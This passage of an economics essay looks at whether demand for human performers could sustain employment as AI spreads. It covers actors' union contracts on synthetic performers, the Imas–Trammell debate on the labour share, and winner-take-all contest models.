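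The new contract closes several gaps in the 2023 terms. Replicas that studios make from ordinary footage now have the same protection as scans. If a studio uses a replica supplied by the actor, it must pay at least the normal day rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. Studios also may not use replicas to get round a strike when they need the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work, which protects the union's bargaining power.

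The contract restricts synthetic performers but doesn't ban them. Studios agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and promise not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain with it. If they break these rules, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages larger than the wages a human would have earned.

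The two sides never defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The union had been expected to ask for a simpler payment equal to the wage of the actor the synthetic performer replaced, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" in the industry. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable while the use of such performers was still hypothetical. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the vaguer rule will also deter studios, because each case could take about a month and nobody knows what an arbitrator will decide. A producer must also show that the synthetic performer offers something that a replica of a real, paid actor could not.

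The deterrent is probably strong for small parts, where a producer would spend a month arguing to save only $1,283. It is weaker for a film designed around a generated cast, where the saving could run to millions and the producer can plan for the delay. The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves out any figure that a person voices. The contract binds only companies that sign it, and makers of vertical micro-dramas, very short episodes watched on phones, mostly work outside it. If AMPTP companies start making them in earnest, the union may ask for talks, but if these fail, it can only publish advice for actors who negotiate for themselves.

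British actors bargained later and with a clearer threat. In December 2025, Equity, the UK performers' union, balloted 7,746 eligible members on whether they were prepared to refuse scanning on set. Turnout was 75%, and 99% of voters said they were, according to Screen Daily's *Equity AI ballot*. In November 2026, Equity put a three-year offer from Pact, the producers' trade body, to its members, who voted until 30 November. If they accepted, the deal takes effect in January 2027. Producers would have to pay for using a replica and get permission for each project, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Minimum fees would rise by 24.1% over three years on films costing more than £50 million, and by 9% in television.

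Equity has published less about what a British producer would have to do before using a synthetic performer. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that the union promises safeguards that "prioritise human creativity in the industry". In June its general secretary, Paul Fleming, had called the American terms, which commit to favouring human performances, a global minimum standard, according to Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*.

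Neither deal gives actors much control over AI training, which is used to create synthetic performers. Equity asked for informed consent and told its members that the offer contains no explicit protection. Under the American film and television contract, a studio that sells performances to an outside company to train a public AI system must tell the union and, if asked, discuss the sale. The 2025 advertising contract does require the performer's consent.

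### What audiences have paid for

No large studio has yet released a film with a synthetic lead in cinemas, so the box-office evidence comes from films that digitally altered or recreated real actors. *Alien: Romulus* took about $350 million worldwide, although many fans disliked its digital recreation of Ian Holm. *Here*, released the same year, used AI to make Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger, and took about $16 million on a budget of around $50 million. People had many other reasons to see *Alien: Romulus* and skip *Here*. At most, the comparison shows that a film people want to see can succeed despite an unpopular replica in a supporting role.

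In late 2025 Amazon added AI-made English dubs to several Japanese animated series, including *Banana Fish*, and withdrew them within days after viewers mocked the flat delivery. Viewers objected mostly to the quality, so they may stop objecting if the software improves.

Online criticism of AI-generated adverts may not reflect what most viewers think. Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advert in 2024 drew heavy criticism, much of it from artists, but ordinary viewers who tested it for the research company System1 gave it close to the highest possible score. This fits the experiments with computer games, in which customers paid no more when they knew that a person had made the product. The film industry has more reason to care whether a performer is human. Synthetic actors can't win Oscars, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026),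 which makes them less attractive for prestige films but matters very little for adverts.

Live theatre offers the strongest evidence that audiences want human performers. London's West End sold about 17.1 million tickets in 2024, more than before the pandemic. Broadway took a record $1.89 billion from 14.7 million admissions in the 2024–25 season. But that was only 3% more than in 2018–19, while general prices had risen by about a quarter, so Broadway's revenue fell in real terms. These figures also come from a time when nothing could replace a stage actor, so they are weak evidence of what people will choose once cheap AI-generated drama is widely available.

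Even when theatre is thriving, it employs few actors. Broadway has 41 theatres, and if each had a show with a cast of 25, they would employ about 1,000 actors in total. Stars take much of the extra money there too. In spring 2025, George Clooney's *Good Night, and Good Luck* became the first play to take more than $4 million in a week. Digital replicas can also perform on stage. Since 2022, a purpose-built arena in London has sold millions of tickets to *ABBA Voyage*, in which digital versions of the four singers perform with a live band, without the real members having to be there.

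### Where careers begin

The argument that audiences will protect acting therefore holds best for actors they already know. Fans of Denzel Washington want to see him, which a synthetic performer can't offer, though a digital replica of him might. The argument also holds for most stage acting, because the actors' presence is a large part of what audiences pay for. It fails for extras in crowd scenes and unknown actors in local adverts, since nobody chooses the film or the product because of them. Dubbing falls in between. Many German viewers know the voice that has dubbed a particular star for years and complain when it changes, but few would notice who dubbed a minor character such as a hotel receptionist.

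Actors often become known through that anonymous work. Before *Breaking Bad* made him famous, Bryan Cranston appeared in commercials, dubbed Japanese animation into English and voiced monsters in *Power Rangers*. Those jobs paid his rent while he learned, and producers could now generate most of that work with AI. Beginners can still learn in small theatres or by posting their own videos, and AI tools may let them make a convincing film with no budget. But few of these routes pay, so they favour people with family money or a job that leaves their days free.

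Studios also have an interest in beginners getting work, because they will need experienced actors in ten years. But a studio that uses AI to generate its one-line parts keeps all of the saving, while all studios share the harm of having fewer trained actors. So no studio has much reason to keep hiring beginners for the industry's sake.

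## Could spending on human performance keep most people employed?

At today's level of spending, few people make a living from chess, sport, music or acting. If AI made most other things cheap, people could spend far more on performers, and on nurses, teachers and waiters. Some economists think this shift could keep most people in work. Others expect human services to end up with a tiny share of a very large economy.

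### The case for optimism

Imas set out the optimistic argument in *What will be scarce?* in April 2026. AI makes goods cheap wherever buyers don't care who produced them. People can then buy more with the same money, which makes them richer in effect. They spend a larger share of their budget on things with a high income elasticity, meaning that spending on them rises faster than income. If the elasticity is 1.5, a 10% rise in income raises spending by about 15%.

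Imas expects many of these goods to come from the relational sector, where the human provider is part of the value. This sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as live performance. Jobs would move there as they once moved out of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although farms produce far more food.

The main evidence comes from the earlier shift of workers from farms to factories and then to services. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) uses data from 39 countries to explain that shift. One possible cause is prices. Factories keep getting more productive while a haircut takes as long as ever, so haircuts become relatively expensive and take up more spending and workers, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The other is income, because as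 people get richer, their demand grows more for some things than for others, even if prices stay the same. Imas attributes over 75% of the shift to income effects. In a June 2020 version of the paper, Comin and colleagues attribute over 73% of the job movement predicted by their model to income effects. They also mention that Timo Boppart, using a different model and American data, gave the two causes roughly equal weight.

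These results are for services as a whole, which include banks and phone companies as well as nurses and singers. Comin and colleagues found that income elasticity varies widely within services, so a strong effect for the whole category is only weak evidence of a strong effect for performance.

Household budgets are more direct evidence. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, according to Imas. The entertainment category includes televisions and pets, so not all of that money goes to entertainers. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) similarly found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

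Ozimek makes a related argument about what he calls the human touch. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and the official forecast is that their number will fall by only 1% over the next decade. More expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets. Starbucks cut back on automation and hired more baristas per store after deciding that customers stayed longer when the service felt personal.

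Waiters are a weaker example of demand for the human touch than they seem, because a tablet can't carry plates. Ozimek also makes a more modest claim than Imas, whose argument requires an income elasticity above one. Ozimek thinks the human touch is a normal good, but a normal good can have an elasticity of only 0.5. In that case, if incomes rose tenfold, spending on it would roughly triple, and its share of the budget would fall by about two-thirds.

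### An economy of concerts

Trammell shows how far the optimistic argument could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Imagine that people can buy only two things, goods that machines make without any human help and performances that only people can give. Someone with K units of machine goods and L units of human performance gets this much satisfaction:

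u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The term e^−K shrinks towards zero as K grows, so machine goods can provide at most 10 points of satisfaction. Human performance can provide at most 1 point, so it is pleasant but not necessary.

Prices settle in proportion to the satisfaction that one more unit of each good brings, because buyers would otherwise switch to whichever gave them more for their money. One more unit of machine goods adds about 10e^−K points, and one more unit of performance adds about e^−L. Multiplying each by the quantity people buy gives the share of spending that goes to human work:

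labour share = L·e^−L ÷ (L·e^−L + 10·K·e^−K)

The number of people available to perform barely grows, so L stays at 1 while machines multiply.

| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of performance | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

From the first row to the last, machine goods become five times as plentiful, but one more unit becomes about 3,000 times less valuable, so machine owners sell far more but earn far less relative to performers. Someone whose house is full of everything robots can make would rather have a concert ticket than twice as much of everything else. Nearly all spending therefore goes to concerts, even though people like them only mildly.

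Spending on human performance could keep most people employed only if people run out of uses for what machines make. If the value of one more unit of machine goods halved every time their quantity doubled, spending on them would keep pace with spending on performance, and labour's share of income would stay constant. If the value fell more slowly than that, labour's share would shrink as machine output grew.

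Even if a high share of national income went to wages, few people might earn a living from work. Trammell points out that wages could keep a noticeable share solely because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's pay shrank relative to the economy.

### Why Trammell doubts it

Trammell thinks the preference for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share but not prevent it. Many things besides human performance will stay scarce. Nobody can mass-produce natural beaches, historical artefacts or cleared flight paths for private jets, and a company with a patent can keep its product scarce on purpose. People could spend the money that the example gives to concerts on any of these instead. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1%, and wages in those industries come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

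People and governments may also never get enough of some things that machines provide. Spending on armies, lawyers and advertising is competitive, so a firm that has doubled its legal budget may want to double it again once its rival has caught up. Trammell adds life-extending medical treatments and philanthropy, since a donor who has everything can still want to help more people.

Time may limit spending on human performance more than anything else does. A concert takes an evening as well as the price of the ticket, and people give up more by spending that evening there as the alternatives improve. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films. In another version of his example, each person divides the day between human performance, which gives 1 point for a whole day, and machine entertainment, which gives N points once machine goods are plentiful. If N is 0.5, people spend the whole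 day on human performance, but if N is 2, they spend none of it that way, even if tickets are free.

Real people like variety, so they wouldn't switch so completely. The example also leaves out the hours people would gain if machines did their jobs, some of which they could spend at matches and concerts. But performers can't overcome a shortage of time by charging less, as they can a falling price.

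The reason Trammell stresses most is that new products give people other things to spend money on. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that the country would one day spend all its income on singers, because people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would take as much human effort as ever. A thousand years later, singers receive almost none of the country's income. People did run out of uses for more horses, but then they bought cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

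Trammell's modern example is Coca-Cola. Americans drink many times more soda than they did a century ago, and the company, unlike workers with their labour, can limit the supply of its original drink to the most profitable amount. If 7Up had been the only other soda, drinkers would have tired of it and paid more and more for Coke. Instead, other companies invented new drinks, and original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Trammell expects the same to happen to human performance as a whole, because the more people pay for it, the more others can earn by inventing something to replace it. Intelligent machines could do much of the inventing.

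The analogy is imperfect because human performance isn't a single, unchanging product. People have invented chess streaming, women's professional leagues and television drama, and performers could invent more. The outcome depends on whether new kinds of human performance appear as fast as new machine products. History somewhat supports Trammell, since the whole sector is still only about 1% of American GDP after a century of new kinds of entertainment. He accepts that sport may be an exception, because even an enormous effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi.

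Trammell's last reason is that while some of the very rich will compete for status by hiring people, others will compete over who owns the most. Those who invest most of their money end up with more of the world's wealth than those who spend it on singers, so the investors' tastes count for more over time. In a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas replied that once machines were so plentiful that additional ones earned little, investing would become less attractive and the rich would spend more. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. A rich person who buys a football club for status pays athletes' wages, but a club needs only a few dozen players.

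### Are performers the right test?

Imas's main objection is that performers are too narrow a sample of human work. He told Patel that the ballerina is the wrong comparison and that he would rather look at doctors. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls pharmacies, diagnoses the patient and delivers the diagnosis. If machines did everything except the last task and patients paid more to hear the news from a person, Imas would count the job as relational. He estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, about three in ten workers.

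Trammell replied in a comment under Imas's essay that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to future spending. The rich also spent more than the poor on human performers in the Middle Ages. Society as a whole has since become hundreds of times richer, by his estimate, but it spends almost nothing on human performers, mostly because people invented other things to buy. Nobody could have predicted how an American with $40,000 a year spends it in 2026 by looking at a medieval lord with forty times the average income.

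Imas thinks the comparison fails because the medieval rich had no cheap automated goods to buy instead, whereas today's rich have them and still buy handmade clothes and private lessons. Trammell replies that they may do so only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would prefer. He concedes that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the sector's share of spending may have grown a lot over time.

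Trammell's argument is stronger for performers, since their share has stayed tiny through many centuries of growth. Imas's broader category matters more for total employment, but the evidence on it is thin. His experiments on exclusivity used art prints and T-shirts, and the appeal of owning something exclusive tells us little about why a patient wants a human nurse. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) separates goods that buyers value for the story of their making, such as handmade ceramics, from services that depend on someone being present, such as therapy. It argues that treating the two as one leads people to predict too broad a premium for human work.

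The 50 million figure also counts whole jobs, including many tasks where nobody cares whether a human does them. If 40% of the work in those jobs required a person and machines did the rest, 20 million people could provide the same services. Employment would hold steady only if people wanted two and a half times as much human contact as they get now. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say how demand would respond, and would need to ask customers what they would pay for each service with and without a person.

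Hubmer's research supports both sides. Economic growth on its own should have raised the labour share, because richer households buy more labour-intensive goods. According to Trammell's account of the study, the American labour share fell anyway because firms found new uses for machines faster than households' tastes shifted towards human work. Imas accepts that the labour share may keep falling and argues only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. In his conversation with Patel, he also mentioned research suggesting that the labour share hasn't fallen at all when measured consistently.

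### Work without a living wage

Comparative advantage would leave people some work even where nobody cares who does it, but that work might pay very little, as in the room-cleaning example. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind describes economic models with different outcomes. In one of his own, machines push workers into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. In a more optimistic model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people, but the results depend heavily on that assumption. Susskind concludes that no economic law guarantees enough well-paid work for everyone.

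In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what people would be paid once AI can do every kind of job and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, includes hospitality, crafts and literature.

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because any essential task left to a fixed number of human workers would hold back growth. People keep some supplementary work because the computing power needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere. Restrepo thinks this could include live performance, so singers might keep their jobs for that reason. Imas instead thinks audiences would insist on a human performer.

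In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, much as the price of renting a machine capped the room-cleaner's pay. Wages stay above zero because computing power is never free, but they stop rising with the economy. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less outside the zone than they could make inside it, the economy would produce more by letting them move there, so a competitive market must already be paying them at least that much. This assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. The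 result also applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

Restrepo's wage cap assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human, so that a patient would eventually choose a tireless AI therapist over a person. That may well be true of therapy, but perhaps not of a race between people. A sprinter's pay would depend instead on how much money and time spectators were willing to spend on sprinting, and Trammell's doubts apply there.

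### What ten times the spending would buy

Suppose Imas is also right about performers, and Americans spend ten times as much on arts, entertainment and recreation as they do now. The sector's total wages would rise from about 0.6% of today's GDP to about 6%. All US wages total roughly 60% of GDP, so the sector's workers, including performers, would receive the equivalent of a tenth of all wages now paid.

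If everyone in the sector earned today's average wage, that money would employ about 17 million people, or a tenth of the 166 million Americans in work. But performers' pay is very unequal. In 2017, the top 5% of performers took 85% of concert revenue. If the new wage bill were split the same way, the remaining 15% would be enough to pay about 2.5 million people the average wage. Including the top 5%, the sector would employ about 2.6 million people, or 1.6% of those in work.

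Even 2.6 million is probably too high, because the calculation counts the wages of the sector's gym staff and ticket sellers as performers' pay and divides the remaining 15% equally. But many performers would accept less than the average wage, and if they earned half of it, the number would be about 5 million. How unequally the money is divided matters more than the size of the budget. If performers received all the wages paid in the United States today and divided them as concert revenue is divided, only about 26 million people would earn the average wage.

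Streaming income shows the same pattern. An act making a living from recordings would generate at least $30,000 a year on Spotify, and perhaps 35,000 acts worldwide now do. If every act's income rose tenfold, all those now generating at least $3,000 would reach that level. Spotify's published thresholds suggest there are about 160,000 of them. Ten times the money would therefore support fewer than five times as many acts. In a sport with a fixed number of places, such as American football, it might support hardly any more players.

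Spending on performance could rise tenfold and still be a small share of the economy. With an income elasticity of 1.5, incomes would have to rise about 4.6 times for that to happen, and the sector's share of the economy would only roughly double, to about 2.4%. That would support about twice as many performers as now if they expected their pay to keep up with everyone else's income. For the share itself to rise tenfold, incomes would have to rise a hundredfold.

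The relational sector as a whole already has 50 million jobs, far more than performance. To employ half of today's workers, it would have to grow by about two-thirds, to 83 million. Pay is also less skewed there, because a nurse can't serve millions of people at once as a recorded performer can. If human services do keep most people employed, far more of the jobs will be in caring and teaching than in performing.

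### Who would hold the money

All of this assumes that customers have money to spend. Imas's argument begins with people getting richer, but most people's income comes from wages, which AI would threaten. Vishnoi points out in *Who Pays for What Remains?* that teachers, musicians and carers can't support themselves indefinitely by paying one another. They need money from outside the group because they also have to buy things from the owners of machines, land and software.

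As a rough calculation, suppose these workers spend 40 cents of every dollar they earn on one another's services and 60 cents on rent and machine-made goods. If outsiders pay them $1,000, they earn that $1,000, then $400 from one another, then $160 and so on, for a total of about $1,667. To earn a combined $1 million a year, they need $600,000 from outsiders each year.

Owners of capital could spend their income on tickets and lessons, but ownership is concentrated. The top 1% of American households hold more wealth than the bottom 90%, and 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in the financial markets, according to Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, quoted in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the extreme case where 1% of households received all the income from machines, each would have to employ the workers of 99 other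 households to keep everyone in a job, but would have limited time to watch them perform.

People with little money would also spend little on human performance. In Trammell's two-good economy, with five units of machine goods per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human performance, because machine goods give better value at those prices. Labour receives 52% of income in that economy, but performers do well there only because nearly everybody has roughly the average budget.

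Spreading the money is therefore part of the optimistic case. Ozimek expects redistribution to create demand for the human touch, since more well-off people would buy more restaurant meals, personal training and handmade goods. Imas worries that people who live on a government payment would depend on whoever is in power. Imas sees an advantage in giving everyone a share in companies instead, although nobody knows which companies will make the profits. Trammell suggests that a government could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone.

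Vishnoi doubts that rich patrons could replace such policies. They could fund musicians and schools, but they would choose which ones, and might support a symphony orchestra and ignore a reggae band. Chess already depends on a few patrons.

Ozimek also proposes a wage subsidy, which raises the pay of low-paid workers. If customers will pay $8 an hour for a job and nobody will do it for less than $15, the job doesn't exist. A subsidy of $7 an hour would create it. This works only if customers will pay something, which is why Ozimek thinks lasting demand for the human touch matters so much. A subsidy could help a bar afford a band on more nights of the week, but it wouldn't add places on NFL teams.

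## What happens when more people compete for the same few places?

A place in a professional league becomes more attractive when other jobs pay less, even if the league pays no more than before. If AI pushed down wages elsewhere, more people would probably try to become athletes, singers and actors. How many would try, and what they would give up to do so, depend on how contests pay.

### Pay by rank

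Sherwin Rosen, who explained superstar incomes, also studied contests inside companies with the economist Edward Lazear. In the model of Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, two workers compete for a fixed first prize and a fixed second prize. Each decides how much to invest in skill, luck also affects the result, and winning narrowly pays as much as winning easily. A worker keeps investing until a little more skill costs as much as it is likely to bring in:

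cost of a little more skill = (first prize − second prize) × rise in the chance of winning

Suppose an extra hour of practice raises a player's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. If the winner gets $60,000 and the loser $40,000, that hour is worth $20 to her. Adding $1 million to both prizes doesn't change this, because the gap is still $20,000. If the winner gets $1 million and the loser nothing, the hour is worth $1,000. A larger gap therefore gives players more reason to practice, while the overall size of the prizes affects only whether they enter. When luck matters more, practice improves the odds less, so the gap has to be wider to produce the same effort.

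Both players have the same reason to practise, so both put in the extra hour and each still has a 50% chance. In a company the extra work can be efficient, because the firm sells what both of them produce. Lazear and Rosen use the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president. Her skills haven't tripled, but the hope of that salary made her and her rivals work harder for years. Competition between employers also limits the pay gap, because a firm that set it too wide would push its staff into excessive effort and lose them to a firm with a narrower one.

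Singers don't have that protection. Listeners pay very little for the work of less successful singers, and no employer sets the gap between a star's income and everyone else's.

### From 200 entrants to 400

Suppose a contest has one prize of $10 million, everyone who enters has an equal chance, and competing takes a year in which each contestant could have earned $50,000. People keep entering as long as the average contestant earns more than the outside wage:

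number of entrants = prize ÷ outside wage = $10,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 200

If AI halves the wage people can earn elsewhere to $25,000, 400 people enter instead of 200, but there is still one winner. The average contestant's income falls from $50,000 to $25,000, and the number who earn nothing rises from 199 to 399.

The example probably exaggerates how many more would enter. Chances are never equal, and people who enter because wages have fallen will often be weaker than those already competing. Contestants also respond less sharply than the arithmetic implies, as Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) found in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*. They put 216 students into groups of six. In each round, every student chose whether to compete for 120 points or stay out and receive a fixed payment, which was 6 points in some groups and 48 in others. Those who entered chose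 how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning equalled her share of the total spending.

When entrants knew how many rivals they had, 57% of participants entered in the last 15 rounds if staying out paid 6 points, and 37% entered if it paid 48. The theory predicted 77% and 23%. Entrants also spent far more than the theory predicted, averaging 35 points instead of 20 when staying out paid 6, and 46 instead of 21 when it paid 48.

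The cost of competing also limits entry. Under the experiment's rules, if n people compete as the theory predicts, each gains on average the prize divided by n², after subtracting what she spends on effort. With a $10 million prize and an outside wage of $50,000, only 14 people would enter, and they would spend a total of $9.3 million on effort. Halving the outside wage to $25,000 would raise entry to 20 people and total spending to $9.5 million.

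### The case that too many people enter

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that winner-take-all markets attract too many contestants. In an essay for The American Prospect, Frank explained that when one more person tries to become an actor, society loses what she would have produced in another job and gains some chance that she turns out better than everyone already trying. That chance shrinks quickly as the number of contestants grows. The fastest runner in a school of 1,001 pupils will, on average, be barely faster than the fastest in a school of 1,000.

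Suppose each contestant's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, and the audience values the best performance at $10 million times its quality. The best of n contestants has an average quality of n ÷ (n + 1), so the 13th entrant adds about $55,000 of value and the 14th about $48,000. If each could have produced $50,000 in another job, the ideal number of contestants is 13. But 200 enter, because each considers only her own chance of winning and ignores how much she lowers everyone else's, which Frank compares to pollution. The extra 187 people give up $9.35 million of other work and add only about $665,000 to the value of the winning performance.

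Frank proposes taxing winners more heavily. A 50% tax on the $10 million prize would reduce the number of entrants from 200 to 100, and the other 100 would do something more useful. He therefore thinks taxing top earners could increase economic growth.

According to *Career Lotto* (Grove, Jetter and Papps, 2018), Rosen and Allen Sanderson doubted that so much talent goes to waste. They thought that would-be stars learn from their results and leave once their chances look poor, so trying for a few years may be a sensible gamble. But people have less reason to quit when other jobs pay little. If AI halved what a tennis player could earn in other work, someone who would have left the sport at 20 might stay until 25.

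### Why people take bad odds

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested in 1999 whether people enter contests because they overrate themselves. In each round, participants decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a stated number of winning places, from two to eight. The winners shared $50, with more going to higher ranks, and the other entrants each lost $10. Entrants therefore lost money as a group if there were more than five losers. Chance decided the ranking in half of the rounds. In the other half, it depended on skill at puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events, and participants didn't learn their rank until the end.

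More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Excess entry was greatest among volunteers whose invitation had told them that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good. Judging by their forecasts of how many others would enter, participants expected many competitors but thought they would beat them.

However, six of the eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result, finding only very weak evidence of extra entry when skill mattered. Telling volunteers about the skill test in advance reduced entry, mainly because the women who came entered less often than the men. This was sensible, since the women had also done worse on the quiz. In a second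 experiment, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, skill made no difference to entry. Overconfidence may explain some young men's career choices, but it is a weak explanation for entry into contests in general.

A better-supported explanation is that people give too much weight to a small chance of a huge prize. *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* reports experiments in which contests with one big prize attracted more entrants than games that paid the same on average. Neither a love of competing nor an illusion of control explained the difference.

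Grove and colleagues followed the careers of 13,447 tennis players born between 1977 and 1986, from age 13 to 30, and estimated how much prize money a teenager at each ranking could expect to win. About 1% of players earned almost half of the prize money. Teenagers were more likely to keep playing if their expected earnings were high and predictable. But they were also more likely to continue if they had a tiny chance of an enormous income, even when their expected earnings were no higher.

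Grove and colleagues calculate that without this long tail of huge incomes, boys would on average be 23% less likely to continue, and girls 5%. These percentages depend on their model, because no such version of tennis exists. The results still support Frank and Cook over Rosen and Sanderson, because tennis players get a new result almost every week and should find it unusually easy to judge their chances, compared with a novelist who waits a year for a publisher's answer.

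### If other work is worth less

Frank and Cook's case for keeping people out of these contests depends on the contestants having more valuable work to do elsewhere. If a machine could do the job a singer would otherwise do, and do it for almost nothing, society would lose very little when she spent ten years trying and failing to become a star. AI would therefore weaken their case.

The loss doesn't shrink as quickly as wages do, because lower wages also bring in more contestants. In the earlier example, 200 people gave up $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. After wages halve, 400 people give up $25,000 each, which adds up to the same amount. The total falls only if too few people have the talent or interest for the number of contestants to keep rising in proportion. It did fall in Boosey and colleagues' experiment, where each group had only six members. When the pay for staying out dropped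 from 48 points to 6, the total that entrants in a typical group gave up dropped from about 108 points to 21.

When the alternatives were worth less, entrants lost less by abandoning other work, but they did not spend less on beating one another. Their spending rose from about 102 points per group to 122, more than the prize was worth, although that rise could be due to chance. In groups where entrants didn't know how many rivals they had, spending doubled from about 62 points to 128.

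Frank's standard example of an arms race is anabolic steroids. Athletes take them to gain an advantage, which disappears once everyone takes them, but the damage to their health remains. He argues that football fans get little extra enjoyment from watching opposing linemen who weigh 300 pounds instead of 250. Overtraining similarly leaves athletes with injuries but no lasting advantage. None of this harm depends on what the athlete could have earned in an office.

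Debt from training is harder to repay when other work pays less. Suppose a tennis player borrows $100,000 for coaching and travel, fails, and repays the loan with a tenth of her wages. Ignoring interest, that takes 20 years on $50,000 a year and 40 years on $25,000. Even people who win a place can end up in financial trouble. Kyle Carlson, Joshua Kim and colleagues (2015) followed NFL players drafted between 1996 and 2003 and found that about one in six had filed for bankruptcy within 12 years of retiring. Long careers and high earnings gave little protection. Years of practice also leave people with a narrow skill, so someone who leaves gymnastics at 22 has to start again in another field, where there may be fewer jobs.

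Rules that stop everyone from competing too hard would still be useful. According to the encyclopedia article *Winner-Take-All Society*, economists call them positional arms control, and they range from steroid bans to progressive income tax. Frank and Cook (2013), in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, also favour agreements to reduce the top prizes. By Lazear and Rosen's reasoning, a narrower gap between prizes would give contestants less reason to ruin their health for a slightly better chance of winning. Paying prize money to more of the places below the top would also leave fewer people with nothing.

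### Big fish in small ponds

First place is a positional good, but a society can add contests, from county championships to new video games, and each has its own first place. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Frank asks whether people do better as the leading figure in a small group or as a minor one in a large group. He thinks people compare themselves mostly with those around them. Friedman's *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* describes an exchange in which Frank cites Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. If that is right, a county champion can be proud of her title no matter how good the national champion is.

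Frank's evidence suggests that people accept lower income in exchange for high local rank. According to Cafe Hayek's *David Henderson on Robert Frank* (2007), a blog post that quotes a critic of his work, Frank argued that pay within firms varies less than standard economics predicts. Three salespeople who bring in $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 might earn $48,000, $60,000 and $72,000. On Frank's reading, the best of them gives up $8,000 for the pleasure of ranking first, and the weakest gets an extra $8,000 for putting up with ranking last. Other economists explain flat pay differently, for example as insurance against a bad year.

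Amateurs often pay to compete. More than 50,000 people run the New York City Marathon each year, and most of them pay over $200 to enter with no chance of a prize. American families spent an average of $1,016 on a child's main sport in 2024, 46% more than in 2019, according to the Aspen Institute, which studies youth sport. This money supports coaches and organisers, so youth sport provides a living for adults rather than for the children who play.

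Smaller contests can pay their winners if audiences care about them. Suppose the $10 million contest is split into 100 county contests and fans spend the same total. Each county champion earns $100,000. At an outside wage of $50,000, the contests still attract 200 people, but 100 of them now win. If fans keep watching the national champion and spend only a tenth as much on the county contests, each county champion gets $10,000, which is less than either outside wage.

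Minor-league baseball shows how hard it is to pay players from local ticket sales. Major-league clubs pay the players at their affiliates because a few of those players will eventually be good enough for the top team. Independent leagues, without this backing, usually pay much less. Golf's tour for players over 50 pays a good living, but mostly to players fans remember from the main tour.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee see specialisation as a way to avoid competing with stars. In an extract from their 2014 book, published by Talking Points Memo as *The Superstar Economy*, they suggest that it may pay better to be the leading author on managing the clock in American football than the thousandth-best children's author. But they accept that niches don't always pay well. Only 4% of the app developers they mention had earned more than $1 million, while three-quarters had earned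 less than $30,000.

### Online creators

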